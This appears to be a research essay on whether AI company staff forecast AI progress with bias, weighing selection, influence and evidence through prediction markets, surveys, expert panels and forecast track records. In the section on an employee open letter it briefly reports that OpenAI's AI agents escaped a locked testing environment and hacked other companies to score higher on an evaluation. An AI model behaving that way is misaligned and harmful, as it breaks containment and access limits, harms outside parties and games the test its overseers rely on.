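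*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) found that, across all markets where an outcome could be good or bad for Google, the good outcomes were overpriced by about 10 percentage points. The overpricing was about 24 points in markets on whether projects would finish on time, but too small to distinguish from zero in markets on demand for Google's products. In markets on events outside the company, traders were too pessimistic.

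This pattern could mean that people were trying to look good. Prices appeared on the home page of Google's internal website, and someone working on a late project might bet on its success to reassure her boss. But staff could be blunt. They bet heavily against one of the company's hiring goals, which it had missed for six quarters in a row, and an executive joked that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company".

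Cowgill and Zitzewitz also knew who was trading. People who worked on a project, and their friends, tended to bet on its success, though the statistical evidence is strong only for the friends. The friends had less reason to impress the project's managers, so a shared mistake is at least as plausible an explanation for their bets as an attempt to impress them.

Newly hired employees were more optimistic than those who had been there longer. If pay and colleagues gradually made people more optimistic, the longest-serving employees should have been the most optimistic. The result fits selection better, since people tend to join companies they think will do well. It also fits inexperience, because most of the new employees came straight from university and may have mistaken ambitious targets for predictions.

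One finding does point to influence. When Google's share price rose by 2%, a fairly ordinary daily change, the price of good outcomes was 3 to 4 percentage points higher than on an average day. The effect disappeared within two days, so the shares probably hadn't risen on real news about the projects. Staff apparently became more hopeful about deadlines because the stock had gone up. The share price change is a little like Murrie's random assignment, since it changed people's mood or wealth without changing who worked at Google.

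Good outcomes were overpriced by about 21 points when the markets began in 2005, but this optimistic bias had essentially disappeared by late 2007. Traders with good past results profited by betting against it, and those who did badly were less likely to take part in the next quarter. These departures made the group more accurate because Google's traders left after losing bets, whereas published opinion got worse when stock analysts left because of their gloomy views.

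Other companies' markets suggest that optimism is not inevitable. At a basic-materials company, staff bet mostly on outside events such as commodity prices and showed almost no bias. At Ford, staff greatly overestimated how well focus groups would like new car features. But betting on good news there always meant buying, so the prices might partly reflect a preference for buying over selling. In the final version of their paper, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) single out Google's optimism as the most notable flaw.

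Quick feedback seems to have corrected Google's traders. Their questions were settled within three months, and they could see who had lost. AI timelines lack this feedback, since an engineer who expects AI to outdo people by 2032 will have to wait years to find out.

### Attachment to a theory

In psychotherapy research, experts can be partial without a sponsor. The people who run a trial comparing two therapies have often trained in one of them, or invented it. Lester Luborsky and colleagues reported in 1999 that the therapy a researcher favoured tended to show better results. Later meta-analyses by Thomas Munder and colleagues also linked researchers' allegiance to results.

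To study this, someone has to decide which therapy each researcher favours. In *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy*, two investigators read each trial's introduction, methods and reference list without looking at its results. They rated its authors' allegiance to a therapy from 0 to 5 and counted any score above 0 as allegiance.

Hiding the results from the raters prevents the results from biasing their ratings, but it doesn't show that allegiance came before the evidence. Yan Leykin and Robert DeRubeis argued in 2009 that an association between allegiance and results does not prove bias. A researcher may favour a therapy because earlier trials showed that it works, and the therapy may then do well in her trial because it works.

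Suppose there are a hundred pairs of therapies, and one therapy in each pair is truly better. After reading the earlier literature, researchers favour the better therapy in 75 of the pairs. They then run fair trials that always identify the better one. The favoured therapy will win 75 of the 100 trials, and a statistician who saw only the allegiances and the winners might conclude that the researchers had cheated.

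One way to separate selection from influence is to compare therapies that work about equally well, since researchers can't have used earlier evidence to pick the better one. Munder and colleagues did this for different versions of trauma-focused therapy, and researchers' allegiance to a therapy still predicted the results. This is evidence of bias if the therapies were as equal as Munder and colleagues assumed. But allegiance might also improve patients' outcomes without biasing anyone's judgement, because the researcher's team may deliver the favoured therapy with more skill.

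The same problem arises with AI staff who are attached to the idea of rapid progress. Many became attached to it by watching rapid progress, so their enthusiasm and their forecasts would be correlated even if pay and loyalty affected neither.

### How large is each?

The studies measured different things, so their results are only loosely comparable. The table converts them to standard deviations where possible. For the stock analysts, the conversion assumes that opinions follow a bell curve and that analysts say "buy" above some fixed level of enthusiasm.

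| Study | Size of the gap | What could have caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Murrie and colleagues, opposing experts scoring the same files | Up to 0.85 standard deviations | Influence |
| Neal, psychologists willing to work for each side | 0.12 standard deviations, in attitudes | Selection by the experts themselves |
| Malmendier and Shanthikumar, affiliated and other analysts' recommendations | About 0.23 standard deviations | Selection and influence |
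| Cowgill and Zitzewitz, Google staff against real outcomes | About 10 percentage points, falling to roughly zero | Selection, influence and inexperience |

Among forensic experts, influence looks larger than selection. But this doesn't carry over to AI companies, because the effect of selection depends on how strongly people's views determine where they work. Most forensic psychologists will work for either side, while few people who think AI is decades away will join a company to build it. In the earlier invented model, where the 10% of people with the earliest forecasts went into AI, selection moved the group's average by 1.76 standard deviations, twice the largest gap Murrie's team found between opposing sides.

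Selection came to 14 years in that model. An influence of 0.85 standard deviations would produce a gap of about 7 years between opposite sides, and perhaps half that between a company's staff and someone with no sponsor. Nobody has measured either number for AI staff, and the selection figure is an assumption about who joins. The studies do show that influence can be substantial after 15 minutes with a lawyer, so we should not assume it is small when a sponsor has had years to influence someone.

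### Designs that would work on AI company staff

The most useful study would collect forecasts from people before and after they join an AI company, along with forecasts from similar people who never join. Suppose the joiners at first expect AI to outdo people at most mental work in 2036, and the others expect it in 2045. The job can't have caused this nine-year gap, because nobody has started work yet. Two years later, the joiners say 2031 and the others say 2042. Both groups presumably reacted to public news, but the joiners' forecasts moved five years and the others' moved three. In this invented example, selection accounts for nine years of the final eleven-year gap, and the job accounts for two.

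The two years would combine the effects of influence and of evidence that only insiders have. Outside testers who work with the same unreleased models but are paid by someone else could help separate these effects. The figure might also be too low, because joiners selected for early dates should drift towards later ones. The researchers would also have to keep surveying people who quit.

A company could test for conscious distortion within a week by asking a random half of its staff to give a forecast under their own names and the other half to give one anonymously. Any gap beyond chance would show how far people adjust what they say for an audience. Like the comparison of analysts' two statements, this test would not detect influence that has changed what people believe.

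Murrie's experiment would also be easy to adapt. Researchers could hire outside forecasters, give them the same file of evidence on AI progress, and randomly tell each one that the client is either an AI company or a fund betting against AI shares. They could tell a third group nothing about the client, to measure how far each sponsor moved people from a neutral forecast. The experiment would measure the effect of a short contract on an outsider, so it would probably understate the effect of a career.

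Internal betting markets would work best on questions with quick answers, such as whether a model will reach a certain score by the end of the quarter. If staff were consistently too optimistic about those, that would be a reason to doubt their longer forecasts too. But corporate prediction markets have a mixed record, as Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* points out. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior management shut down or restricted a market after it predicted trouble for a project.

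At any publicly traded AI developer, researchers could also repeat the test that linked Google's share price to its employees' optimism. They would ask a few staff each day for their timelines and check whether the answers shorten when the shares rise. A rise might reflect real news about AI, so researchers would also need to check whether the timelines lengthen again two days later, as they should if the staff had only been in a good mood.

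## Do people who work at AI companies forecast differently from other experts?

Nobody has run these studies on AI company staff, but several surveys compare their forecasts with other people's. A broad sample of people who work in AI gave forecasts similar to those of computer scientists and economists. Staff at the few leading companies may well expect faster progress than other experts, but few of them have answered the same questions. The chief executives of those companies have publicly predicted much faster progress than expert panels expect.

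### A gap of two decades

Before today's surveys, AI Impacts argued that a person's forecast depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as general optimism and how they read the history of technology. Optimists are more likely to enter the field, so AI researchers should expect human-level AI sooner than equally well-informed outsiders do. The same selection should happen within the field, because researchers who choose to work on general AI (AI that can do most of what a human mind can) presumably think it is feasible soon.

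AI Impacts compared groups of forecasters using a collection of public predictions from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The median researcher on general AI expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside that subfield. AI researchers in turn expected it sooner than people outside AI did. The samples were small, with 13 statements from 2000 onwards by researchers on general AI, 16 by other AI researchers, 6 by futurists and 6 by anyone else.

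Selection would produce these gaps, but so would expertise, as AI Impacts admits. People who work on general AI may expect it sooner because they understand it better. Most futurists don't build AI systems, yet they gave slightly earlier dates than even the researchers on general AI. This is a little evidence against the expertise explanation, but six statements are too few to settle much.

AI Impacts treats the gaps as a probable upper limit on the selection bias, since knowledge or wishful thinking might account for part of them. This limit holds only if no other factor shifts forecasts in the opposite direction from selection. If selection made general AI researchers' forecasts thirty years too early, and their expertise made those forecasts ten years later, the gap would be twenty years, ten less than the selection bias.

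Researchers who work on general AI are the smaller group, so their forecasts should be further off. Suppose they make up a tenth of AI researchers and the field as a whole is right on average. If the two groups' forecasts are 20 years apart, the researchers on general AI are 18 years too early and everyone else is 2 years too late. The smaller group also made a large share of the predictions. About 80% of the surveys that AI Impacts had recorded were aimed at AI researchers, and around half of those at researchers on general AI. Averaging the published forecasts therefore gave a lot of weight to the people whom selection affects most.

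### What the expert panel found

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has collected forecasts since June 2025. Its first three rounds included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers, along with 60 superforecasters, who have top records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

The organisers compared every pair of expert professions on every question where one answer clearly meant faster AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20, and the organisers reported seeing no real differences between the professions. If the comparisons were independent, 32 would be surprisingly many, but the same people answered all the questions, so one unusual group could produce several differences.

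This seems to contradict the popular idea that people in the industry expect faster progress than other experts. But only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The rest came from other AI companies or joined through their publications and referrals, and including them could hide a difference between those 20 and other experts.

A rough calculation shows how large that difference could be. Suppose the 20 leaned towards faster progress on every question by 0.85 standard deviations, the largest gap between opposing experts in Murrie's experiment, and the other 56 answered like everyone else. The industry average would shift by only 0.22 standard deviations, but about 70 of the 408 comparisons should still have been significant, more than twice as many as the organisers found. If the 20 leaned by 0.4 standard deviations, the expected number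 would be about 31. A very large difference is therefore unlikely, but the panel's results are consistent with staff at the leading companies expecting moderately faster progress than other experts do.

Superforecasters differed from the experts a little more clearly. They were statistically indistinguishable from experts on 69% of forecasts, expected less progress on 26% and more on 4%. This difference fits the selection argument, since most superforecasters earned their records on geopolitical questions and did not choose a career in AI. It could also arise because the experts knew more about the technology.

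### The superforecasters catch up

By the spring of 2026, that difference had shrunk, and on some questions it had reversed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the panel's eighth round, in April and May, when members forecast when general AI would exist. To qualify, a commercially available system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

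The median expert's date was 2050, and the median superforecaster's was 2047. Both dates assume that general AI arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group considered 80% likely. The experts' overall chance of general AI by 2050 is therefore about 40%, and it does not reach 50% until the late 2050s. The dates are also for when most panellists would agree that general AI exists, which might be some time after it arrives.

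Superforecasters also expected faster progress than the experts did on a shorter-term question. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037.

The panel had asked about AI's effect on society by 2040 nine months earlier, using a scale on which 7 is a "technology of the decade" and 8 is a "technology of the century". Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters moved about twice as far, which halved the gap. People without an AI employer changed their views at least as much as people who might have one, so an employer's influence is a poor explanation for the change. More likely, both groups responded to news about AI.

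These results cover all the experts, most of whom don't work at AI companies. They show that a forecaster can come to expect more from AI without working for a company that sells it.

### Growth forecasts

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI industry staff, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about the US economy between October 2025 and February 2026. All five groups also estimated how likely it was that AI progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid, where "rapid" meant that AI would surpass people at most mental and physical tasks.

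Karger and colleagues combined the industry staff and policy researchers into one group of "AI experts" for most of their analysis. The growth figures in the table are each group's median forecast of annual growth in the late 2040s.

| Group | Average chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 | Economic growth | Economic growth if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
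| AI industry and policy experts | 16.1% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 18.1% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The AI experts rated the chance of rapid progress only about two percentage points higher than the economists did, and the public rated it highest of all. People within each group disagreed far more than the groups did, with the middle half of the AI experts giving answers between 5% and 20%.

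The professions differed more on how rapid AI progress would affect economic growth. The economists' median forecast was 3.5% a year, which would double the economy in about 20 years. The AI experts' median was 5.3%, which would double it in about 13. But the middle half of the AI experts' forecasts ranged from 3.1% to 10%, a much wider spread than the gap between the two medians. The survey suggests that any bias among people in AI affects their view of how much AI will matter more than their view of how fast it will improve. But economists may also know more about how slowly economies absorb new technology. In their written explanations, many of them cited the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity.

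Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's former employer, funded the study. Given its early interest in short timelines, it might have hoped for more dramatic results than growth of 2.5%, so its funding is unlikely to explain the results.

### Who answers an eight-hour survey

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and their final sample contained 69 economists, 25 policy researchers and 27 people from the AI industry. They sent about 2,200 of the invitations to industry staff, and 30 of those people (roughly 1.4%) completed the survey. The survey took eight hours on average and paid experts $100 an hour, which probably wouldn't attract many engineers who own shares in an AI company.

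With a response rate that low, Meng's formula for self-selected samples implies that a correlation of only 0.05 between industry staff's optimism and their willingness to respond would put the sample's average off by about 0.43 standard deviations. That is half the largest gap in Murrie's experiment and more than twice the expected error from a random sample of 30 people. Nobody knows the real correlation, or even its direction. Enthusiasts might respond more because they like discussing AI, or less because they are busy building it.

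The economists who responded were younger, less cited and more often European than those who did not respond. Karger and colleagues had enough economists (69) to correct for experience and location, but too few industry staff to do the same. They warn that the results for industry staff describe the people recruited, not the industry as a whole.

Another comparison suggests that recruitment matters. In February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered a shorter version of the same survey. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, and its median AI expert gave it 23%. In the original sample, those medians were 10% and 15%. The two samples of economists therefore differed by ten percentage points, while economists and AI experts in the same sample differed by only three to five. Timing may explain some of the difference between the samples, since many people in the original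 sample had answered months earlier. Even so, a gap of a few points between professions is hard to interpret when two samples of one profession can differ by more.

### The staff of one leading company

Anthropic's survey of its own employees avoids the shortage of respondents from leading AI companies, but it compares staff with the public rather than with other experts. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that 1,334 staff and 10,980 US adults responded in August 2026. On average, the staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, measured in working hours, while employed adults expected 28%.

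Some of that gap reflects people's jobs rather than their outlook. Many Anthropic employees write software, which AI does well, while most Americans do other work. A programmer and a plumber with identical expectations of AI would therefore give different answers. The question about a Nobel-level discovery allows a fairer comparison because it concerns the same event for everyone, and the gap on that question was 91% to 39%.

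Anthropic's researchers also put each person's answers into an economic model. The median employee's answers implied that the US economy would grow by 17.1% in 2030, and the median adult's implied 5.4%. Karger's AI experts forecast 2.5% for the years to 2030, but much of the difference between the two studies comes from the model, so comparing 17.1% with 2.5% would exaggerate how much more bullish Anthropic's staff are. When Karger's team asked the public for a growth forecast directly, the median was 2.4%, less than half of what the model produced from the public's answers.

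Sacher and colleagues found that employees and the public reasoned alike about jobs, since in both groups people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The two groups also had similar views of what AI can do today, but disagreed, mainly about how far it will get by 2030. If inside knowledge explains the disagreement, it is probably knowledge of how quickly the technology is improving.

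People who work at AI companies do have firsthand knowledge of how AI changes work. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. They also followed individual employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Employees who have seen this in their own jobs have a reason to expect it to continue. But Anthropic has rebuilt its work around AI, and its employees may overestimate how quickly hospitals and law firms will do the same.

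The survey can't separate the effect of this experience from selection or influence, and its comparison group makes this harder because experts outside the companies also expect more from AI than the public does. In the first three panel rounds, the public predicted less progress than the experts in 71% of forecasts. Any group of AI specialists would therefore show part of Anthropic's gap. Measuring the rest would require asking computer scientists at universities the same questions.

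### Interviews with researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) come closer to that comparison in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, though with very few people. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 researchers, including seven at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. They asked whether AI would automate AI research and whether this could start an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a better one at increasing speed.

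Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. The academics were more likely to see major obstacles and more sceptical of explosive growth. One PhD student argued that current models could not produce ideas that change a field, partly because even experts struggle to recognise such ideas in advance.

The interviewees offered all three explanations for the divide. Some at the companies mentioned selection, saying that "deep believers" often leave academia to join them. Sceptics mentioned influence, saying that companies have reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors. One former company researcher attributed the difference to evidence. He said people inside had heard repeated arguments that progress would stop and had watched each one fail.

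The company researchers also described regular discussions of self-improving AI, which their leaders encouraged. One researcher said that academics could lose funding for raising the subject, and a PhD student thought it could make them look like cranks. So the gap may partly reflect pressure on academics to sound sceptical, and their forecasts are not necessarily neutral.

The four former employees had mixed views. If selection alone explained the divide, they should resemble current employees, since they had joined the same companies. If influence explained it, their views might have shifted back after they left. But people who develop doubts are also more likely to leave, and four people are too few to tell these explanations apart.

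Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and many of those who took part had written about self-improving AI, attended workshops on related topics or been recruited through personal contacts. The academics among them were therefore probably more interested in the subject than most academics. If so, people at companies and universities may differ more than the interviews suggest, at least in how seriously they take the idea.

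### What the chief executives predict

Company leaders have predicted much faster AI progress than the experts on the panel. In January 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". OpenAI's Sam Altman thought that general AI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. In the panel's first rounds, experts on average predicted that only 23% of panellists would choose rapid progress as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. This gap doesn't show whose predictions were more accurate.

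The leaders also expected larger effects on jobs. Karger and colleagues cite Amodei's warning that unemployment could reach 10–20% within five years. The AI experts in their study, some of whom work in the industry, forecast 8% unemployment by 2050 even if AI progress is rapid.

A chief executive's statements are not a sample of what the staff believe. Even the Anthropic employees who expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 agreed to a weaker claim than Amodei's prediction, because a system could make one great discovery in chemistry and still be worse than most people at many other things.

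A company's leader has stronger reasons to promise rapid progress than an employee answering a survey, because investors, customers and potential recruits are listening. One startup founder whom Field's team interviewed said the leading companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and must manage investors' expectations to do so. But selection is also stronger among leaders, because people who start a company to build general AI are probably among the most convinced in the field. Some of them would make the same predictions even if they had no investors.

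Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in August 2025 that general AI might arrive in five to ten years, a later date than Amodei or Altman gave. His laboratory belongs to Google and has less need to impress outside investors. If that need led people to forecast earlier dates, we would expect his to be later, but a comparison of three people with different temperaments is barely evidence.

### Shares and signatures

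Employees' shares give them a reason to welcome optimism about AI, and their companies hire more easily when talented people think the work is urgent. Yet in July 2026 many employees publicly asked for a way to slow the technology down.

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that all 1,134 people who signed on the first day worked at companies building frontier models. The number of signatories later passed 1,300.

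Someone who talked up AI only to raise the value of their shares would have little reason to sign this letter, because the companies might release their most profitable products later if the government used such tools. The letter is therefore some evidence that the signatories believe what they say about how powerful AI could become.

People often reply that calls for regulation serve incumbents. A large company can afford lawyers and safety tests that a new rival can't, so rules that slow everyone down may protect whoever is ahead. Anthropic's position on open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, lends this some support. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign a letter in favour of such models, and that Amodei called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's. Both would suit a company that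 sells access to its own closed models, although Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open weights.

The incumbency argument explains the companies' behaviour better than the employees'. Staff at younger laboratories such as Thinking Machines also signed, even though strict rules could hurt them. The signatories' view is not unusual, either. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

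A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman paused the company's model training and said the pace of development might have to be controlled. People who sign a letter after an event like this may be responding to evidence, whatever shares they own.

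Employees risked little by signing, however. The letter asked for the means to slow down but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei signed it himself, and some of his employees may have felt that they should too. OpenAI endorsed the effort in a statement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that said only that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. Most of the companies' staff didn't sign. Anthropic alone has several times as many employees as the letter has signatures.

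The letter is good evidence that its signers weren't deliberately exaggerating, but it provides little evidence about when general AI will arrive. People who joined an AI company because they expected powerful AI soon would probably have signed even if their forecast was twenty years too early.

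## Have the groups that expected faster AI progress been more accurate?

In forecasts made a few years ago about AI performance on benchmarks and in mathematics, people who expected faster progress were usually closer to the truth, although almost everyone expected too little. The main exception is the leaders of AI companies, who expected several advances sooner than they came. The records below cover these leaders and AI experts in general, but not the companies' ordinary staff.

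### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject specialists forecast events related to AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, rewarded accuracy and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the scores.

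Four of the questions were about what AI systems would be able to do. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| What happened | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
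| Gold standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

The experts did better on all four, but they were surprised too. They put the chance of an olympiad gold by 2025 at about 8%.

On climate technology, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

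In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, which moved faster than either group expected, but less accurate on climate technology, which moved more slowly. Shifting every specialist's forecast towards the superforecasters' to correct for enthusiasm would have improved the hydrogen forecasts but made the olympiad forecasts worse.

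Two fields are too few to show whether the AI experts knew something that the superforecasters didn't or were just inclined to expect fast progress. Someone who knew nothing about either field and assumed that all technology moves fast would also have beaten the superforecasters on AI and lost to them on climate.

Experts' accuracy may also depend on the kind of question. A benchmark score rises as soon as one laboratory builds a better model, while cheap hydrogen requires factories, power lines and customers. Specialists may be good at judging what is technically possible but bad at judging how long everyone else will take to adopt it. If so, AI experts' success with benchmarks is a poor guide to how accurate their forecasts of economic growth will be.

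Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual superforecasters and experts did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about things that change slowly.

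The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation, which is a large gain. But taking the median could not remove the error about AI that both groups shared.

The organisers also found that the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100 were all close to zero. With only 38 questions, luck accounts for much of anyone's score, so the tournament could have missed a weak link. Still, the results give no reason to trust one side's long-run views because of its short-run record.

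### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems. Mathematicians had solved only one by August 2025, when the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked experts how likely AI was to solve or substantially help solve another. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the experts gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

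It happened within about a year. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents an AI-generated proof that the equations describing fluid flow can break down. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs and confirmed it the next day.

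The outcome can't show which profession forecasts best, because computer scientists, industry staff, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public had all given similar answers. It does help distinguish between individual experts, because the quarter with the highest forecasts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, while the quarter with the lowest gave 10% or less. The outcome therefore favours the higher forecasts over the lower ones by at least 5 to 1.

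The panellists' written reasons show that they differed in how far they discounted a claim from an AI company. Many of those with high forecasts cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems and might need a year or a year and a half. Those with low forecasts mostly didn't mention this, or dismissed it as corporate talk. One expert cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious.

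Hassabis had a sponsor's interest in the answer, and the president had no obvious one. But 20 months after Hassabis spoke, an AI system did solve the problem DeepMind had been working on, though it was OpenAI's system. Panellists who gave his statement no weight because of who he was ignored useful evidence. This is a single case, and other executives' promises have turned out worse.

Some of the forecasts may have been low mainly because of the prize rules rather than doubts about AI. The rules require at least two years between publication and an award, and many panellists thought this made the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible to meet. Someone who expected a proof in 2026 and an award in 2029 could have given a low number and still been right about the technology.

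Many AI researchers had expected far slower progress than the panel did. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) cites a survey from December 2024 of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast for *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, roughly in line with the panel. But only 17 people had answered, and the question was stricter because it required the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

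The 2054 forecast is evidence against the idea that working in AI makes people too optimistic. These researchers had chosen AI as a career, and their median forecast was 28 years too late.

The first proof did not change expectations enough. Superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

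People inside the companies were surprised too. On 1 September, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six remaining problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). If so, some of the best-informed people were too pessimistic a week before the announcement. But a company benefits from saying that its model surprised its own researchers, so this remark deserves a small discount.

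### Benchmarks, task length and revenue

Todd, himself a LEAP panellist, compared forecasts from early 2025 onwards with the results up to October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it by less, and that company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic.

He isn't a neutral judge, because in March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of general AI by 2030, and fast progress makes that article look good. But he also reports that his forecasts underestimated progress, even though they predicted faster progress than most.

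The table compares some of these forecasts with results. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems. Task length, as measured by the research organisation METR, is how long a human expert would need for the longest software tasks that an AI system completes 80% of the time.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
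| Task length, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters 4% | 5.7% |

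The forecasts of task length went out of date almost at once. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. METR published a new figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year, and in October he thought this was on track. The three groups' forecasts were within half an hour of one another, so this question is also of little use for judging which group forecasts best.

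Extending the trend, a method nobody beat in the 2022 tournament, would have underestimated progress here as well. In late 2025, METR's trend pointed to a time horizon of about three hours by the end of 2026, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. Todd thinks his early forecasts were less accurate because progress had sped up in 2024 and he expected it to fall partway back to the earlier, slower trend.

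People who expected fast progress may have expected too much in some areas. Todd thinks he might have been too optimistic about revenue. His median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion by the end of 2026, and he still expects the result to fall within his range. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Karger's survey found that economists and AI experts disagree most about the economy, and the results so far can't show which group is right about it.

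### The pace of AI 2027

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, which describes month by month how AI might automate AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. They included many numbers in the scenario, so they can check how closely events have followed it.

They express the result as a pace. If the scenario had a score rising by 20 points in a year and it rose by 15, the pace would be 75%. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put the overall pace at about 65%. They revised this to about 75% in July as more data came in. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70–90%.

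At that pace, AI made 11 to 14 months of the scenario's progress in the first 16 months, which put it two to five months behind. Revenue was ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026. By Todd's account, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year at that point.

The gap may have closed since then. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, discuss a METR estimate that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. They calculate that, by this measure, progress is five months ahead of the scenario. METR's estimate is very uncertain, however. METR would not be surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times the old rate, and at the low end most of the acceleration would disappear.

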